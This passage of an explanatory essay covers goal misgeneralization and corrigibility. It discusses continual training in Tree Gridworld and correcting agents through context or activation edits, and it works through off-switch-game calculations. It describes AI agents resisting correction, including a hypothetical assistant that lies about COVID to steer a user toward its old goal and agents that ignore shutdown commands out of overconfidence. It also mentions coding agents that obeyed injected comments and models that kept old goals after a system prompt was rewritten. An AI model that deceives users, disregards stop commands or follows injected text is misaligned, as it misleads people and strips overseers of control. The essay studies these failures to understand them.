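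A program could search for difficult partners, as regret-based training searches for difficult mazes. But the order is hidden in the spheres game, so even an ideal agent will make some mistakes. The minimax-regret paper extends its guarantee to such cases, with a bound that allows for the regret no policy can avoid.

Minimising the worst case could also make the agent too suspicious. Suppose an agent follows every partner at first and stops after the first penalty. With an anti-expert, it will certainly incur a penalty at the second sphere. An agent that ignores its partner and guesses has only an even chance of a penalty there. If both are equally good at finding the order afterwards, the second agent does better in the worst case. Training only for the worst case could therefore teach the agent to ignore all partners, even if most were experts it could have learned from.

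A faulty procedure for inferring goals seems harder to correct by further training than a known proxy. In CoinRun, developers had to vary only the position of the coin, and a little variation helped a lot. For an agent that infers its goal from a partner, they would have to vary how, when and how often the partner is wrong, and also teach the agent to act without one. No comparable experiment shows how much variation that would take. A fixed proxy that nobody has identified could still be harder to correct than a procedure with an obvious fault.

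### Training that continues during use

Developers could also let training continue while the agent is in use, so that its mistakes lead to further updates to its weights. Shah and colleagues studied this in Tree Gridworld, a game that never resets and in which the agent never stops training. The agent gains a point for each tree it chops down, and the world has room for ten trees.

New trees grow faster when more are standing. With n trees left, the probability that a new one appears at the next step is

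r = max(r_min, 0.3 × log(1 + n)/log 11).

This is about 29% with nine trees and 9% with one. With none, it falls to r_min, which the researchers set to one in a million. The best long-term policy is therefore to chop less when trees are scarce.

At first, the agent was so clumsy that getting better at chopping always earned it more reward, so its experience fitted both "chop sustainably" and "chop as fast as possible". As it improved, it cut down every tree in most copies of the world and then earned almost nothing for a long time. It later learned to leave the last few trees standing, and the trees recovered. By the end, it mostly left trees alone when there were six or fewer, and there were usually between six and nine trees.

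The recovery depended on the trees' small chance of growing back. The agent was learning in 256 copies of the world at once, so even if all of them were bare, a tree would appear in one of them about every 3,900 steps on average. When the researchers set r_min, the minimum chance of regrowth, to zero, the agent cut down all the trees and never recovered. Learning the right goal at that point wouldn't have helped, because no policy could bring the trees back.

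Continued training can therefore repair either kind of wrong goal if the agent's mistakes affect its reward and it can survive them. A CoinRun agent would still find some coins by accident, which could gradually teach it to pursue them. The penalties MEDAL-ADR receives for following anti-experts could teach it to stop, but it might just learn to avoid spheres, as agents trained without a partner did.

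Updating weights during use also has risks. If MEDAL-ADR then spent a long time with only good partners, it might learn to follow every partner again. To preserve the correction, the developers would need to keep pairing it with some bad partners.

### Correcting an agent while it runs

The simplest way to correct an agent without changing its weights is to change its context. This can't give a CoinRun agent a new goal. The coin is already in view, and the agent runs past it. Moving the coin or adding a second one might change the agent's route, but the agent would still head for the end of the level.

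An agent with a fixed goal can also understand an explicit correction without adopting it. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that learned to book restaurants before the pandemic. When the user later asks for a video call, the assistant understands the request but tries to talk her into a restaurant, and falsely tells her that vaccinated people can't catch COVID. The assistant learns from her request what stands in the way of its goal, but the goal doesn't change.

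An agent that infers its goal may be much easier to redirect, provided that the correction changes something it uses to infer that goal. Penalties didn't stop MEDAL-ADR from following an anti-expert, but replacing the anti-expert with an expert might correct it at once, without retraining. The agent switched to an incorrect order when its partner did, and if it takes its order from its current partner, it should also switch to a correct one when paired with an expert.

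Removing the anti-expert isn't enough, because the wrong order stays in the agent's memory after the partner leaves. Resetting the memory would presumably erase it, but the agent would then have no order and would follow the next partner just as readily. Better context therefore corrects the goal for one episode but doesn't change the procedure f.

The same openness also lets a bad source redirect the agent. If developers can correct MEDAL-ADR by sending in a new partner, anyone else who can send one in can mislead it. Language models have a similar weakness when they read text from strangers. The coding agents, for example, followed comments that went against their instructions. A CoinRun agent doesn't have this weakness, because nothing in its context can change its goal.

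Developers might try to solve this by having the agent take corrections only from certain sources. The agent then has to recognise those sources and keep following them as its context fills with other material. Some of the models that Menon and colleagues tested kept pursuing an old goal after the researchers rewrote the system prompt, even though the system prompt was the proper place to set the goal. An agent that infers goals is therefore not always easy to redirect.

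Researchers can sometimes change a running agent's behavior by editing its internal activity instead. Such edits sent the mouse in the mouse network to new places, and inserting a task vector made language models do a different task. These interventions don't depend on the agent accepting correction, but researchers have to find the right place to intervene and would need to keep doing so whenever the fault might return.

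### When an agent gains by accepting correction

Whether an agent has a reason to let people overrule it depends partly on how sure it is of its goal. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017) analyses this using an agent that can act immediately, switch itself off or wait for a person to decide. The agent wants what is best for the person but is unsure whether the action would be good. In the simplest version, the person knows the action's value, U. If the agent waits, the person allows the action when U is positive and otherwise switches the agent off, which is worth 0.

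Suppose the agent gives the action a 90% chance of being worth +2 and a 10% chance of being worth −10. Its expected values are

- acting immediately: 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × (−10) = 0.8;
- waiting for the person: 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.8;
- switching itself off: 0.

Waiting is best because the person will prevent the action exactly when it would do harm. In general, the expected value of waiting is E[max(U, 0)], and the best the agent can do without asking is max(E[U], 0). The first is never smaller than the second, so an agent with these beliefs never does worse in expectation by letting a rational person decide, as long as asking doesn't itself reduce that value.

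The benefit depends on the agent's doubt. Let q be the probability it gives to the harmful outcome. Acting is worth 2 − 12q, and waiting is worth 2 − 2q. As long as acting is better than switching off, which is true for q below 1/6, waiting is better than acting by

(2 − 2q) − (2 − 12q) = 10q.

If asking lowers the agent's payoff by c, perhaps because it takes time, the agent should wait only if 10q is greater than c. An agent that gives harm a one-in-a-million chance would act immediately to avoid losing 0.0001. If it is certain of +2, waiting and acting are both worth 2 before subtracting c, so any positive c makes acting better. If that certainty is wrong, the agent acts without asking and does 10 units of harm.

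Human error has a similar effect. Suppose the person makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. For the agent with 10% doubt, waiting is now worth

0.9 × 2 × (1 − e) − 0.1 × 10 × e = 1.8 − 2.8e.

This is still more than 0.8 if the person is wrong less than about 36% of the time. For an agent that is certain of +2, waiting is worth 2 − 2e. It prefers to act even if the person makes only one mistake in a thousand decisions, because it expects the person's interventions to only do harm.

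An overconfident goal-inference procedure can resist correction just as a fixed goal does, but for a different reason. An agent with a fixed proxy might know that people would dislike its next action, but their dislike doesn't count against its goal. An agent that is overconfident about what people want would stop if it learned that it was wrong, but it sees no reason to check. Neither agent sees a benefit in waiting for human input.

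Enough evidence about what people want could correct an agent that has inferred their goals wrongly, as long as it has some doubt, however small. The same evidence wouldn't correct an agent with a misgeneralized fixed goal, because that agent doesn't pursue what people want. But if the first agent gives zero probability to being wrong, as in the earlier example of partners, it will explain away any amount of evidence, and this difference won't matter.

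### When the agent misjudges the person

In the original game, the agent starts with a sensible set of possible rewards. Carey (2018) argues in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that this assumption is a weak point. In CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a person knows the goal and an agent tries to learn it from the person's behaviour. In Carey's examples, the programmers misdescribe the possible rewards, and the agent no longer has a reason to obey a shutdown command.

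A variation on the previous numbers shows how this can happen. The action is still worth +2 or −10, but the agent can now ignore the person's command. The agent believes that the person wrongly says "stop" to 1% of good actions and fails to say it to 1% of bad ones. These are its beliefs after the person says "stop":

| Probability of harm before the command | Probability of harm after it | Expected value of ignoring it |
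|---|---|---|
| 10% | 92% | −9.0 |
| 0.1% | 9% | +0.9 |
| 0% | 0% | +2.0 |

Obeying is worth 0, so only the first agent obeys. The second considers the command more likely to be a mistake than a sign of harm. A second, independent command would raise its estimate of the probability of harm to about 91% and make it obey. The third would ignore any number of commands. If the action is harmful, the third agent fails because its programmers left out some possibilities, even though it reasons correctly from the ones they included.

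One reply is that designers should give the agent a broader set of possible goals, so it never becomes completely certain. This would help with harms the designers can describe in general terms. It helps less when none of the goals the agent considers resembles the true one, because the agent can then be confident in the best of a bad set. Carey argues for systems that would follow shutdown commands under weaker assumptions. For example, they might need only one small, verified component to work correctly, instead of an entire model of what people want. Carey also discusses why some simple attempts at this have difficulties.

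Complete obedience has drawbacks too. *Should Robots Be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) shows that if a person isn't perfectly rational, an agent that infers the person's preferences can do better than one that follows every order literally. For example, if the second agent in the table has correct beliefs, 91% of the stop commands it receives are mistakes, and it does better on average by ignoring the first one.

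But this depends on the agent having the right model of the person. Suppose the person makes mistakes only 0.01% of the time, while the agent still assumes 1%. If the prior chance of harm is 0.1%, a command to stop now means there is about a 91% chance that the action is harmful. The agent puts that chance at 9% and ignores the command, with an average loss of 8.9. The agent errs because it underestimates how reliable the person is, regardless of how much it cares about them. MEDAL-ADR made the opposite mistake and trusted its partner too much.

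Milli and colleagues also studied what happens when an agent has the wrong model of what a person cares about or how rational the person is. They suggest that agents should decide when to obey but err on the side of obedience. This would limit the damage from an agent that is too confident in its own judgement, but the agent would sometimes follow mistaken orders. It would also still need to know whose orders count, since it would do badly if the partner it tended to obey were an anti-expert.

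These papers study agents that explicitly calculate the value of obeying. A trained network may not do this calculation, so developers would have to teach it when to accept correction. If the people correcting it in training were always right, "obey every correction" and "obey corrections from reliable people" would earn the same reward, so training could produce either rule.
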